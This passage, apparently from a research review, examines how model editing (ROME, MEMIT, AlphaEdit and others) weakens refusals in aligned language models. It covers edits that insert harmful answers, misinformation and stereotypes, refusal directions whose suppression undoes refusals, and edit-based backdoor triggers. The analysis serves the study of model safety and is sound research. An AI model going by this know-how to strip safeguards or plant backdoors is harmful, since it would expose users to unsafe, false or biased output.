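Some of the variation is noise. The paper's rates are all consistent with a test of 700 questions. If the test was that size, two equally safe models would often differ by about two percentage points and occasionally by nearly four. Some of these differences in the table make the edited model look safer. For example, Qwen gave fewer unsafe responses after 1,000 edits with NSE than before any edits.

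Up to 1,000 edits, there is no clear effect. Repeating the 1,000 edits with facts from zsRE gave similar results, with a largest rise of 2.4 points. The severity of the responses didn't change much either. GPT-5's average harmfulness rating for Llama's responses was 1.68 before editing and between 1.65 and 1.70 after 1,000 harmless edits, depending on the method and dataset. If 500 edits with these methods have no measurable effect, a few dozen are unlikely to have one, at least when the facts are as ordinary as CounterFact's. The comparison did not include ROME.

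Beyond 1,000 edits, the results differ by method. After 2,000 edits, AlphaEdit had raised Llama's rate of unsafe responses to malicious questions from 12.3% to 21.0%, an increase too large to be sampling noise. Qwen's rate also rose by more than sampling noise would explain after 3,500 edits with NSE, and probably after 3,000 with AlphaEdit. The result for NSE on Llama is borderline. With MEMIT, the rate never clearly rose on either model.

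Wang and colleagues conclude that sequential editing creates safety risks whether the edited knowledge is benign or malicious. In the table, benign edits create these risks only with some methods and only after well over 1,000 edits. Teaching the model harmful answers does much more damage after far fewer edits.

### Lost refusals or a damaged model?

Editing could make an aligned model give more unsafe responses by weakening its refusals specifically or by damaging the model generally. The remedies would differ, so it matters which happened in each case.

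AlphaEdit on Llama is the best candidate for a loss of refusals without a loss of general ability. At 2,000 edits, where the unsafe rate peaked, the model still preferred the new fact to the old one in 99.0% of cases. Wang and colleagues give no MMLU score for that point, but in Suresh and Hariharan's reproduction of AlphaEdit on Llama3-8B, the score was 0.61 before editing and 0.62 after 2,000 edits. Because this was a separate run by a different group, it only suggests that the model Wang and colleagues tested kept its general ability. When the unsafe rate fell back to 17.9% at 2,500 edits, Wang and colleagues thought a decline in general ability might be the reason, since a less capable model is also worse at giving harmful help.

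Qwen looks more like a case of general damage. After 1,000 CounterFact edits with AlphaEdit, its MMLU score was 0.47, compared with 0.61 with NSE and 0.64 with MEMIT. On a test of grammatical judgement it scored 0.49, compared with 0.70 and 0.78 for the other two. Yet its unsafe rate was still 9.6%, the same as before editing. The unsafe rate rose only later, and by 3,500 edits the model had collapsed. With NSE, unsafe responses rose as the edits themselves began to fail, with their success rate dropping from 99.2% at 500 edits to 87.8% at 3,500.

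A random-edit control and a set of harmless requests would help to settle the matter, but Wang and colleagues report neither.

### When the whole model breaks

The AlphaEdit reproduction does include safe requests, because Suresh and Hariharan used XSTest. They tested four models after every 1,000 edits, up to 10,000. In June 2026 they reported that large-scale editing degrades refusal behaviour as well as general competence. Only Llama3-8B started with a good XSTest score. Its results, on a scale from 0 to 1, include BoolQ, a test of yes/no questions about a passage:

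| Edits | XSTest | BoolQ | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| 2,000 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 3,000 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| 4,000 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 5,000 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| 6,000 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| 7,000 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

The sharp fall between 5,000 and 6,000 edits looks like a sudden loss of refusals. The value 0.33 suggests something else. The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. For refusals, precision $P$ is the share of the model's refusals that were correct, recall $R$ is the share of unsafe prompts that it refused, and

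$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

If half the prompts are unsafe and a model refuses every prompt, then $P$ is 1/2 and $R$ is 1, so $F_1$ for refusals is 2/3. The model never answers, so $F_1$ for answers is 0, and the average of the two is 1/3, or about 0.33. A model that answers every prompt gets the same average.

All four models ended on exactly that value. Llama3-8B also ended on 0.33 in tests of grammar and paraphrase, which have two possible answers too. The most likely explanation is that the edited models were giving one kind of response to everything. This assumes that the test used a balanced sample of XSTest, because the full set isn't evenly split. We can't tell from the score whether Llama3-8B, after 6,000 edits, was refusing every request, complying with every request, or producing text that the scoring always put in the same category.

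Suresh and Hariharan suggest, based on this convergence, that editing may affect such abilities less than it affects knowledge. But if a model that gives the same response to every prompt would score 0.33, the models converged because none of them could still tell safe prompts from unsafe ones.

The other three models add little evidence. GPT-J and GPT2-XL never had refusal training and scored 0.41 and 0.42 before any edit, so they had almost no refusal behavior to lose. Llama3.2-3B started at 0.39 and fell to 0.33 after 1,000 edits, while its MMLU score dropped from 0.54 to 0.16. A high editing score doesn't rule out such damage. After 2,000 edits, the model still preferred the new fact in 97.5% of cases, although its MMLU score was down to 0.09.

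Another problem is that the edited models wrote incoherent text, which Suresh and Hariharan traced partly to a function in the released AlphaEdit code that could mishandle prompts of different lengths. Replacing the function seemed to fix the unedited models' output but not the edited models', and they could not determine whether the editing or the code caused the remaining incoherence. Some of the results are also hard to reconcile. At 5,000 edits, Llama3-8B preferred the new fact only 49% of the time, no better than chance, yet its XSTest score was as high as before editing.

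Despite these doubts, Llama3-8B was clearly badly damaged beyond about 5,000 edits, and its refusals were damaged too. The smaller drop over the first 3,000 edits, from 0.84 to 0.70, may be more relevant to refusals because MMLU scores stayed level meanwhile. It also overlaps with the range in which Wang and colleagues saw unsafe responses rise. But the score recovered fully by 5,000 edits, which a steady loss of refusals wouldn't explain, and an F1 score can fall just as easily when a model refuses harmless requests as when it complies with harmful ones.

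### How much depends on the method

Edit counts from different papers are not directly comparable, because a single weight update can include many edits. Li and colleagues inserted facts one at a time, so 500 edits took 500 updates, and by then MEMIT had reduced the Llama 2 base model's MMLU score to zero. In their main experiments, Suresh and Hariharan inserted facts in batches of 100, so 2,000 edits took only 20 updates.

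Results also depend on a method's settings. Wang and colleagues measured an efficacy of 99.3% for MEMIT after 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, while Fang and colleagues found 65.7% on LLaMA3. The two groups evidently ran MEMIT differently, so the good safety results Wang and colleagues reported for it may not carry over to other set-ups.

AlphaEdit's weaker record is more surprising, since it is designed to protect what a model has already learned. But the sample of Wikipedia facts it protects includes no examples of refusing harmful requests.

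Newer methods have pushed the point of collapse much further out. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, studied two of them, UltraEdit and RLEdit, which remained effective through 20,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, made in 200 steps. Both methods use what the paper calls lifelong normalization. For each edit, the method collects the input to the edited layer and the gradient that indicates how the layer's output should change. It joins them into one vector $z$ and rescales each component:

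$$\tilde z = \frac{z - m}{\sigma},$$

where $m$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over all the edits so far. The method then computes the weight change from the rescaled vectors, with a penalty on large changes. Ma and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this keeps each update small and makes successive updates interfere less and less.

Removing the normalization made performance collapse immediately. With normalization, the second half of a sequence of edits went better after the first half than on its own, because the first half had already made the running averages accurate.

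So the number of edits doesn't by itself determine when a model breaks down. If most of the danger after many edits comes from general breakdown, methods like these should remove much of it. They would not necessarily prevent a more specific loss of refusals, like the one AlphaEdit may have caused in Llama. Ma and colleagues base their case for stability on how well the edits work, but edits can work well even when the model refuses less.

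### Newer and larger models

Wang and colleagues made harmless CounterFact edits to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the largest aligned model in these experiments, and measured unsafe rates of 13.0% with NSE, 12.7% with MEMIT and 11.7% with AlphaEdit. They list no rate for the unedited model, so the figures don't directly show a change. The edit success rates give an indirect clue, since only 41.5% of NSE's edits took hold, while all of MEMIT's and AlphaEdit's did. If successful edits weakened refusals, MEMIT and AlphaEdit should have had higher unsafe rates than NSE, but their rates were slightly lower. MMLU scores were about the same for all three methods, at 0.77 to 0.79.

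Li and colleagues compared six sizes of Pythia, a family of open base models, and concluded that larger models tolerate editing better. Their figures for ROME partly contradict this. After ten edits, the model with about 1 billion weights still scored 25.5% on MMLU, while the one with 12 billion had fallen from 26.2% to 2.6%. All the Pythia models started close to 25%, the score expected from guessing on a four-option test, so they had little knowledge to lose. None of them had refusal training. For aligned models, the only evidence on size comes from one 14-billion-weight model with no unedited baseline.

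## What happens when the edit itself teaches harmful content?

The edits discussed so far were meant to be harmless. When someone instead edits a harmful answer into an aligned model, the main question is whether the model also complies with other harmful requests, on the same topic or different ones. In the first experiment to test this, a single edit roughly doubled the share of unethical responses on its own topic but hardly changed the share on other topics.

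### One harmful answer, then other questions

Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024) compiled NicheHazardQA for *Sowing the Wind, Reaping the Whirlwind* because they needed harmful questions sorted by topic. Of its 500 unethical questions, 378 fall under six topics, including fake news and weapons technology. An unsafe model wrote the questions, and the researchers kept only those that a safer model objected to. The unsafe model also answered each question, and GPT-3.5 checked that the answers were unethical.

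For each topic, they picked one question at random and used ROME to write its unethical answer into the chat version of Llama 2 7B. Before and after the edit, they asked the model the remaining questions on that topic and about 150 questions from the other five topics. GPT-4 judged the responses, and the table gives the percentage it judged unethical, with simple averages over the six topics.

| Topic of the edit | Same topic, before | Same topic, after | Other topics, before | Other topics, after |
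|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 24.6 | 53.4 | 35.4 | 38.1 |
| Fake news | 30.1 | 66.0 | 30.4 | 34.5 |
| Cruelty and violence | 30.7 | 52.5 | 33.3 | 35.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 19.5 | 67.3 | 38.7 | 37.3 |
| Controlling learners' thoughts | 30.7 | 38.4 | 24.3 | 29.1 |
| Weapons technology | 35.3 | 74.3 | 26.4 | 28.5 |
| Average | 28.5 | 58.7 | 31.4 | 33.8 |

The rise in unethical responses within a topic is too large and one-sided to be chance. The percentages for weapons are consistent with a test of 82 questions, in which 33 responses changed from ethical to unethical and only one changed from unethical to ethical.

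Responses on other topics changed in both directions. After the weapons edit, 12.5% of these responses became unethical and 10.4% became ethical. Averaged over all six edits, about 14% got worse and 12% got better. Hazra and colleagues emphasise the responses that got worse and describe some of these shares as substantial, but they conclude that the harm is mostly confined to the edited topic. Youssef and colleagues summarise this work as showing that the edited model also gave more unethical responses on other topics. That is true on average, but the increase is only about two percentage points.

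How far the harm spreads within a topic seems to depend on how narrow the topic is. Hazra and colleagues repeated the test with HarmfulQA, which sorts 1,960 harmful questions under ten broad academic subjects. The share of unethical responses rose for six subjects, most in education (from 22.4% to 32.7%) and social sciences (from 21.4% to 31.6%). It stayed the same for science and mathematics, and fell for business (from 26.7% to 22.5%) and health (from 10.8% to 8.8%). On DangerousQA, a set of 200 questions not sorted by topic, it rose from 3.7% to 7.9%.

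The way ROME works may explain part of this. The subject of each edit was a phrase from the harmful question that identifies what the question is about. In one published example, the phrase is the name of the topic. Other questions on a narrow topic are likely to contain the same phrase or a similar one, so they produce a similar key vector and receive some of the same change. If so, much of the spread within a topic is the edit generalising as an editor would want, and the model may still refuse as readily as before when the phrase is absent. Hazra and colleagues did not separate out same-topic questions that avoid the phrase, which would be needed to test this.

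General damage to the model does not explain the result. The unedited model scored 46.9% on MMLU, and the edited models that Hazra and colleagues tested scored between 46.6% and 46.9%, including the one that gave the most unethical responses on NicheHazardQA. After long runs of factual edits, by contrast, it was hard to tell lost refusals from a broken model.

### How well the result holds up

Hazra and colleagues edited models with answers that complied with unethical questions. They present their finding as a danger of accurate edits and write that a single correct edit can weaken a model's safeguards, but they checked that the answers were unethical, not that they were true. Even a true answer to a question about building a weapon is harmful content, so the experiment doesn't show that correcting facts makes a model less safe.

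Hazra and colleagues did not test an edit with the same subject and a harmless answer, so their experiment can't show that the harmful content caused the rise. The closest comparison is *Safety Arithmetic*, where single harmless edits on sensitive topics raised the same model's rate of unsafe responses on NicheHazardQA by about 7 points. The harmful edits raised the rate by 30 points on their own topic, so the content very probably matters within a topic. They raised it by only 2 points on other topics, so there is no sign that a harmful answer does more harm there than a harmless one.

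The 30-point rise is also much larger than anything the researchers found with other models or with MEMIT. These are the average percentages of unethical responses on the same six topics, each tested after an edit on that topic:

| Model | Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | ROME | 28.5 | 58.7 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | MEMIT | 28.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama 2 13B chat | ROME | 9.1 | 15.8 |
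| Gemma 7B | ROME | 16.2 | 24.2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | ROME | 30.0 | 32.8 |

All the averages rose, but four of them rose by only 3 to 8 points. On some individual topics, unethical responses fell sharply. After an edit with a harmful answer about fake news, Mistral's unethical responses on that topic fell from 47.2% to 23.5%. Gemma's fell from 37.3% to 8.5% on weapons. Hazra and colleagues don't explain these falls. On the larger Llama model, the average for other topics fell slightly, from 11.2% to 10.7%, and the HarmfulQA average did not change, even for questions on the edited subject.

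Some of this variation has nothing to do with editing. The unedited Llama 2 7B gave unethical responses to 19.5% of the conspiracy questions in the ROME experiment and 33.3% in the MEMIT one, so a change of 10 or 15 points on one topic is weak evidence by itself. Each figure also seems to come from a single edit, so we can't tell how much the results depend on which harmful answer was used. Adding up to three more harmful answers on the same topic didn't have a consistent effect. The share of ethical responses that turned unethical rose with each added edit about cruelty, but for weapons it peaked at two edits and then dropped.

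The wording of the prompt also mattered. When told to think step by step, Llama 2 7B averaged only 19.9% before editing. Its average rose to 33.8% after editing with ROME but barely changed with MEMIT, at 19.7%.

Hazra and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether a response raised ethical concerns, which is a looser test than whether it would help someone do harm. This may be why the unedited model already "failed" on more than a third of the weapons questions. They also read responses by hand and report that when both the edited and unedited models answered unethically, the edited model's answer was often more blatant. That would be important if it holds in general, but they give examples without a count.

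### False claims that a model should not make

Misinformation is another kind of harmful content. In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) inserted false claims into five aligned models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Some claims contradicted everyday knowledge, for example about what vaccines contain. Others used rare technical terms from fields such as medicine and geology. After each edit, they asked the model directly about the claim. They also tested what they call portability, which is whether the model still gives the attacker's intended answer when it must apply the claim more widely, such as when a question uses another name for the same thing.

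These are the percentages of questions that the models answered with the false claim after an edit with ROME:

| Model | Everyday, direct | Everyday, portability | Technical, direct | Technical, portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 90 | 72 | 52 | 29 |
| Mistral v0.1 | 85 | 55 | 83 | 17 |
| Mistral v0.2 | 73 | 53 | 58 | 13 |
| Alpaca | 45 | 23 | 53 | 6 |
| Vicuna | 75 | 49 | 80 | 13 |

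Chen and colleagues conclude that technical falsehoods are harder to insert. Only two models were clearly less likely to repeat the technical claims themselves, and Alpaca and Vicuna repeated them slightly more often. But portability was much lower for technical claims on every model. This may be because a model has too little information about a rare term to connect the claim with anything else, so the falsehood stays tied to the wording of the edit.

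Putting the false claim in the prompt worked even better on four of the five models, where it succeeded on 94% to 99% of direct questions about everyday claims. Llama3-8B was the exception, at 76%.

Chen and colleagues describe this as bypassing safety training, which overstates the result because the models weren't refusing anything in this test. An edit about vaccines works the same way as a CounterFact edit about the Eiffel Tower, and refusal training was never likely to prevent it. The false claim about vaccines can do more damage, but the experiment is weak evidence about refusals.

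### One biased sentence

Chen and colleagues' work on bias is more relevant to the question of spread. They used BBQ, a set of questions about deliberately unclear situations. A typical one mentions a man and a woman who were late for a meeting and then asks for the secretary's gender. The only justified answer is that there isn't enough information. The bias score is the percentage of questions to which the model gives any other answer.

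They inserted one stereotyped sentence about gender into Llama3-8B and then asked about other groups as well. The scores after editing are averages over five such edits, each tested separately:

| Questions about | No edit | ROME | Sentence in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 63.8 | 86.4 | 63.2 |
| Race | 29.6 | 51.1 | 29.6 |
| Religion | 68.0 | 76.0 | 68.0 |
| Sexual orientation | 59.9 | 76.0 | 64.0 |
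| Disability | 78.7 | 77.6 | 77.6 |

Using ROME to edit a sentence about gender into the model raised the score on race by more than 20 points. Fine-tuning a single layer on the sentence had a similar effect. Putting the sentence in the prompt did not, but it made the model repeat the stereotype more often when asked about it. The spread to other groups therefore seems to come from changing the weights.

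The test is small, with only 25 to 27 questions for each kind of bias. The race scores correspond to about 8 biased answers in 27 before editing and 14 after. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) give the standard deviations over the five edits in a longer preprint of the same paper. For race it was 11.6 points, so the effect varied a lot between individual sentences, but an average rise of 21.5 points is still unlikely to be noise.

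The meaning of the rise is less clear, because the score counts every answer except "not enough information" as biased. A model that started guessing at random or outputting nonsense would score much worse without having learned any prejudice. Each edit replaced the answer "unknown" with the name of a group, so the model may have learned to answer questions it used to decline. That would explain why a sentence about women affected questions about race, and it would resemble a lost refusal more than a new stereotype.

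Other results fit this explanation. Editing in stereotyped sentences about disability raised the race score by 13 points on average, but the disability score fell by 7. That fall is within the variation between edits, but the score should have risen if the model had learned a prejudice against disabled people.

It would help to test an edit that replaced "unknown" with the answer that goes against the stereotype. If that edit raised the scores just as much, the cause would be guessing. A comparison with ordinary factual corrections would also help. Chen and colleagues made such corrections, but compared them with the harmful edits only on tests of general knowledge and reasoning. Neither kind of edit changed the results of those tests much, so a user who checked only general ability would not notice the attack.

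### Editing moral choices

In *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) edited models directly towards both good and bad moral behaviour. Some edits changed what a model says it would do in a situation, and others changed its verdict on an action. To measure the results, they built BehaviorBench from 1,001 scenarios in ten existing datasets. EditRisk-Bench takes its safety items from BehaviorBench. In one easy scenario, a student can either share the credit for a group project or exaggerate their own part in it.

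The narrow edits usually worked. On open models, ROME and a restricted form of fine-tuning were highly effective for both good and bad behaviour, while putting the desired behaviour in the prompt gave mixed results. Closed models, whose weights are not public, could only be edited through the prompt, and on these models edits towards good behaviour succeeded much more often than edits towards bad behaviour. The newer Claude 3.7 and OpenAI's o1 and o3 were considerably harder to push towards bad behaviour than Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o. All of these models are now several generations old, so the figures are of historical interest. Prompt edits also don't test whether a model would withstand a change to its weights.

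Huang and colleagues tested for broad effects by making a single edit and then measuring moral accuracy, the share of scenarios in a whole dataset where the model's choice matched the label. They report extensive shifts on several open models, generally larger with ROME and fine-tuning than with the prompt, but show them only in bar charts without exact values. Editing affected judgements about justice and virtue the most and judgements about duties the least.

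General ability hardly moved. These are Llama3-8B's accuracies in percent, averaged over five ROME edits in each direction:

| Test | No edit | Edit towards bad behaviour | Edit towards good behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 62.2 | 61.8 | 61.0 |
| Natural Questions (facts) | 33.0 | 33.5 | 33.1 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.4 |
| NLI (whether one statement follows from another) | 85.2 | 84.6 | 84.5 |

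So a broken model does not explain the moral shifts, but a bias towards one answer could. The datasets have balanced labels, so a model that gave every action the same verdict would score about 50%. An edit that teaches a model to call one wrong action acceptable might make it call most actions acceptable. Its moral accuracy would then drop sharply, even though it had not acquired bad values in any deeper sense. Only a score well below 50% would suggest that the model's judgements had reversed.

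Some labels in the harder scenarios are also disputable. In one scenario, a family asks a doctor to end the life of a terminally ill patient who can no longer speak, and the dataset labels refusal as the good action. Choosing the other action lowers a model's accuracy score, whether or not the model has become less safe.

These broad shifts seem to conflict with Hazra and colleagues' finding that harm stays mostly within the edited topic. The difference may be due to the kinds of response tested. Answers to the bias test are a word or a short phrase, and answers to many of the moral questions are a verdict or a choice between two options. A small general shift towards one kind of answer can change many of these responses at once. Helping with a harmful request takes a long response, and the model must first not refuse as it usually would. The evidence that one harmful edit changes a model's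 behaviour far from the edited topic comes mainly from short answers. It is much more doubtful that such an edit also makes the model comply with unrelated harmful requests.

Besides spreading harm across topics, an edit can make a model comply with harmful requests only when the prompt contains a hidden trigger. However, *Mitigating Safety Fallback in Editing-based Backdoor Injection on LLMs* reports that models edited this way often begin to comply and then go back to refusing.

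## Why can a small weight change disturb refusals?

A ROME edit about one subject also shifts the layer's output for other inputs, and the size of the shift follows from the update formula. Let $k'$ be the key for some other input, such as a harmful request. The original matrix returns $Wk'$ and the edited one returns $\hat Wk'$, so the difference is

$$\Delta W\,k' = r\,\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k'}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*} = p\,r .$$

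The fraction $p$ measures how much $k'$ overlaps with the edited key. For the edited subject, $p$ is 1 and the output moves by the full residual $r$. If the keys have no overlap, $p$ is 0 and the output doesn't change. If $p$ is negative, the output moves in the opposite direction.

The effect on a refusal also depends on the direction of the residual $r$. Suppose the model refuses whenever the layer's output has a positive component along a unit vector $u$. The edit changes that component by $p\,(u^\top r)$, so the change is large only if the keys overlap and $r$ has a large component along $u$.

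The earlier example with two-number vectors shows this. In that example, $C$ was the identity matrix, $k_*$ was $(1,0)$ and $r$ was $(0,-2)$. Suppose $k' = (0.6,0.8)$ is the key of a harmful request and the second output coordinate is the refusal score. The overlap $p$ is 0.6, so the edit changes the score by $0.6\times(-2) = -1.2$, from 0.8 to −0.4. With a refusal threshold of 0, the model now complies with the harmful request, although the edit was unrelated to that request.

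This illustration is simplified and does not come from measurements. A real model's internal states have thousands of dimensions, and its refusals depend on many layers. Later steps can also enlarge or shrink the shift. In Gemma 2, for example, a normalisation step rescales the feed-forward output before the model adds it to its running state. Suresh and Hariharan suspect this is why AlphaEdit reached only 45% efficacy on CounterFact with that model, compared with 99% on Llama3-8B.

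### How much keys overlap in real models

*Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) derived the same fraction and measured it between 128 CounterFact subjects in 11 models with up to 13 billion weights. They found some overlap in every layer of every model. Most values were close to zero, but a few were very large.

In one extreme case, the overlap between the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky was above 0.95 in the first layer of four models, and 1.00 in GPT-J. An edit to that layer that changes Mayakovsky's native language to French therefore changes Bukovsky's to French as well. "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" also had an overlap of 1.00 in GPT-J, although different companies make them. Editing methods usually change later layers, where other pairs overlap. Hu and colleagues found more overlap in later layers than in early ones, and less in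 larger models than in smaller ones of the same family.

Comparing inputs' keys directly is a poor way to predict which inputs will overlap. The matrix $C^{-1}$ in the formula gives less weight to directions that are common among the model's keys and more weight to rare ones. In two Llama 3 models, most pairs of keys were nearly at right angles after this adjustment but not before it. An edit for one prompt may therefore have little effect on a prompt with a similar key and a large effect on one whose key looks different.

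All these measurements compare ordinary subjects. Hu and colleagues did not measure the overlap between edited subjects and harmful requests, which would be needed to explain a lost refusal.

The shifts from many edits add up, and their total depends on whether they point the same way. Suppose 2,000 edits each have an overlap of 0.01 with a harmful request and residuals of equal length. If the residuals point the same way, the request's output moves by 20 times the length of one residual. If they point in random directions, they mostly cancel, and the output moves by only about $0.01\times\sqrt{2000}$, or 0.45, times that length. Hu and colleagues describe the interference as growing linearly with the number of edits, as it does in the first case. Real edits probably fall between the two.

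### Which facts spread damage, and which suffer it

ROME's key represents the subject of a fact, so an edit should do the most damage to other facts about the same subject. *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing* (Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues, 2025) tested this on small models that used the GPT-2 design with 6, 12 or 24 layers. The researchers trained these models only on invented facts connecting 200 entities through 50 relations, so they knew everything each model had learned and could check all of it after an edit.

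The experiment used two networks of facts. In one, every pair of entities was equally likely to be connected. In the other, a few entities had many connections and most had few, as in real knowledge. Each edit changed the object of one fact to a new entity. The table gives the percentage of other facts the model still answered correctly.

| Network | Layers | Facts with the same subject | Facts with the same relation |
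|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 6 | 57.2 | 100.0 |
| Even | 12 | 39.6 | 99.8 |
| Even | 24 | 35.9 | 99.1 |
| Uneven | 6 | 47.6 | 99.9 |
| Uneven | 12 | 24.8 | 99.9 |
| Uneven | 24 | 16.5 | 99.8 |

Editing a person's birthplace can therefore ruin many of such a model's other answers about that person, while leaving its answers about other people's birthplaces intact. In the 24-layer model of the uneven network, the edit shifted the layer's output by an average of 5.9 for facts with the same subject and 4.7 for facts with the same relation. The second shift was about 80% as large but changed almost no answers. An answer changes only if the shift makes another answer more probable. The same should apply to refusals, so a shift that flips a borderline refusal can leave intact a refusal that was much more probable than compliance.

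In the uneven network, edits to well-connected subjects did more damage. The rank correlation between a subject's number of connections and the drop in the model's accuracy was between 0.82 and 0.94, compared with about 0.3 in the even network. This may be partly because a subject with more facts has more facts that an edit can damage. Edits that changed the subject's internal representation more also tended to do more damage, although this correlation disappeared in the largest model of the uneven network.

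Editing one fact about a subject was more likely to change another fact about it if the two facts had similar relations, or if a small change in the subject's representation led to a large change in the output. Takahashi and colleagues also conclude that facts are more vulnerable if their objects lie close to many others inside the model, but that difference was often tiny, and in one of the six models it was reversed.

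None of these models could refuse anything, and every name in them was a single token. If the pattern carries over to aligned models, one factual edit is most likely to disturb refusals of requests that mention the edited subject. Standard safety benchmarks probably mention few CounterFact subjects, so they could miss this damage. Testers could check for it by writing harmful requests about the people, places or companies whose facts they have edited.

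### Protecting some inputs can expose others

Null-space projection is meant to prevent spillover by making $p$ zero for a chosen set of inputs. In the example, suppose an editor wants to protect the harmful request's key, $k' = (0.6,0.8)$. The projection matrix $P$ removes the part of any vector that lies along $k'$ and keeps the rest:

$$P = I - k'k'^\top = \begin{pmatrix}0.64&-0.48\\-0.48&0.36\end{pmatrix}.$$

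The smallest weight change that leaves $k'$ alone and still moves $k_*$ by the full residual is

$$\Delta W = \frac{r\,k_*^\top P}{k_*^\top P\,k_*} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\-2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.75\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\-2&1.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

For $(0.6,0.8)$, the second coordinate of the shift is now $-1.2+1.2 = 0$, so the refusal score stays at 0.8 and the model still refuses. But for another input, $(0.8,-0.6)$, which the editor did not protect, projection increases the output shift from $0.8r$ to $1.25r$.

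The shift grows because projection restricts the edit to one direction, and the component of $k_*$ in that direction is only 80% as long as $k_*$. The weight change therefore has to be larger to achieve the same result at $k_*$. In general, if a fraction $f$ of a key's length remains after projection, the weight change has to be $1/f$ times as large, at least in this simple case where $C$ is the identity.

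A larger shift on an unprotected input can also cause over-refusal. The harmless input $(0.8,-0.6)$ starts with a refusal score of −0.6, so the model answers it. A different edit with residual $(0,2)$ would raise that score to 1.0 without projection and to 1.9 with it. The model would refuse the request either way, but projection would make the error larger.

AlphaEdit applies the same idea to batches of edits and many protected keys, with a penalty on large changes and extra protection for earlier edits. Its protected sample contains no harmful requests, so projection could increase an edit's effect on those requests, as it did for the second input in the example. But a real layer has thousands of dimensions, so the extra change might be spread over so many inputs that no refusal is affected much. The example shows only that protecting facts doesn't automatically protect refusals.

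### Why AlphaEdit's protection leaks

Every AlphaEdit edit slightly disturbs even the protected facts. The guarantee holds exactly only if there is some direction in which none of the protected keys has any component. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *BetaEdit* that there is usually no such direction when the sample of facts is large. AlphaEdit therefore treats directions in which the keys have only very small components as if they were unused, with a cut-off of 0.02 on the strength of each direction.

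Liu and colleagues measured this leakage as the total change in the layer's outputs for old knowledge, $\|(W+\Delta W)K_0 - V_0\|$, where $K_0$ contains the old keys and $V_0$ their original values. They made 2,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA3-8B, one at a time. AlphaEdit's leakage grew throughout and was often greater than MEMIT's, even though MEMIT has no such guarantee.

The consequences varied by model. After 5,000 single edits to LLaMA3-8B, AlphaEdit's efficacy was zero, while MEMIT with the same protection for earlier edits still reached 87.1%. On GPT-J, AlphaEdit reached 95.9% and MEMIT 74.5%. These percentages come from a strict test in which the new object has to be the model's top prediction.

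Liu and colleagues' BetaEdit method adds a penalty for disturbing old knowledge and extends the projection to earlier edits. With both parts, LLaMA3-8B kept an efficacy of 89.0% and an MMLU score of 59.0% after 5,000 edits. Removing either part reduced efficacy to zero and MMLU to 10%. Neither part made much difference for GPT-J. The experiment doesn't show whether the models also kept their refusals.

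The leakage result may help explain why AlphaEdit raised Llama's unsafe responses in Wang and colleagues' experiment while MEMIT did not. AlphaEdit did worse than MEMIT in both experiments, and the models are closely related. But Liu and colleagues measured disturbance to facts, and a layer's outputs for old facts can change without making the model refuse less often.

The open directions may also have room for only a limited number of edits. Suresh and Hariharan suggest this as a reason for AlphaEdit's decline at around 5,000 edits, since the protected facts leave a finite space. But some models partly recover by 10,000 edits, which is hard to explain if the space simply fills up, and Suresh and Hariharan could not rule out a problem with the evaluation.

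### How few directions does refusal depend on?

The formula for the refusal score assumed a single direction $u$, which is roughly what Arditi and colleagues found in 2024. According to the summary of their work in *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (September 2026), one direction in the internal activations controlled refusal in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. Researchers estimate such a direction by comparing a model's average internal state on requests it should refuse with its average state on harmless ones. Weakening the state's component along this direction makes the model answer harmful requests, and strengthening it makes the model refuse harmless ones. The 320-billion-weight model in the 2026 paper also depends heavily on one such direction.

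Later studies found a more complicated structure. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found whole regions of directions, called concept cones, that all control refusal. These cones had up to five dimensions in every model tested, including versions of Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, including refusals of requests that involved crime or hate speech, were incomplete, or were beyond the model's abilities. The similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A few pairs were almost at right angles.

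Strengthening any one of the 11 refusal directions made the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, until they refused nearly everything. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced, such as a moral objection or a statement that the model has no body. Suppressing a single direction usually undid only a minority of refusals, while suppressing a mixture of all 11 undid between 70% and 87%. Joad and colleagues conclude that the different kinds of refusal share a common core.

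Refusal occupies a very small part of the model's internal space. Llama-3-8B's internal state has 4,096 dimensions. If a residual pointed in a random direction, its component along one refusal direction would typically be about $1/\sqrt{4096}$ of its length, or 1.6%. Its component within a five-dimensional refusal region would be about 3.5%. Because this fraction is then multiplied by a small overlap between keys, one ordinary edit is unlikely to flip many refusals.

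Residuals are not random, though. Every CounterFact edit makes the model complete a statement with a definite answer, so the residuals might share a component that favours answering over declining. If they do, thousands of edits could slowly weaken refusals even though none has a harmful topic. This is speculation, but researchers could test it by checking whether the average of $u^\top r$ across edits is below zero.

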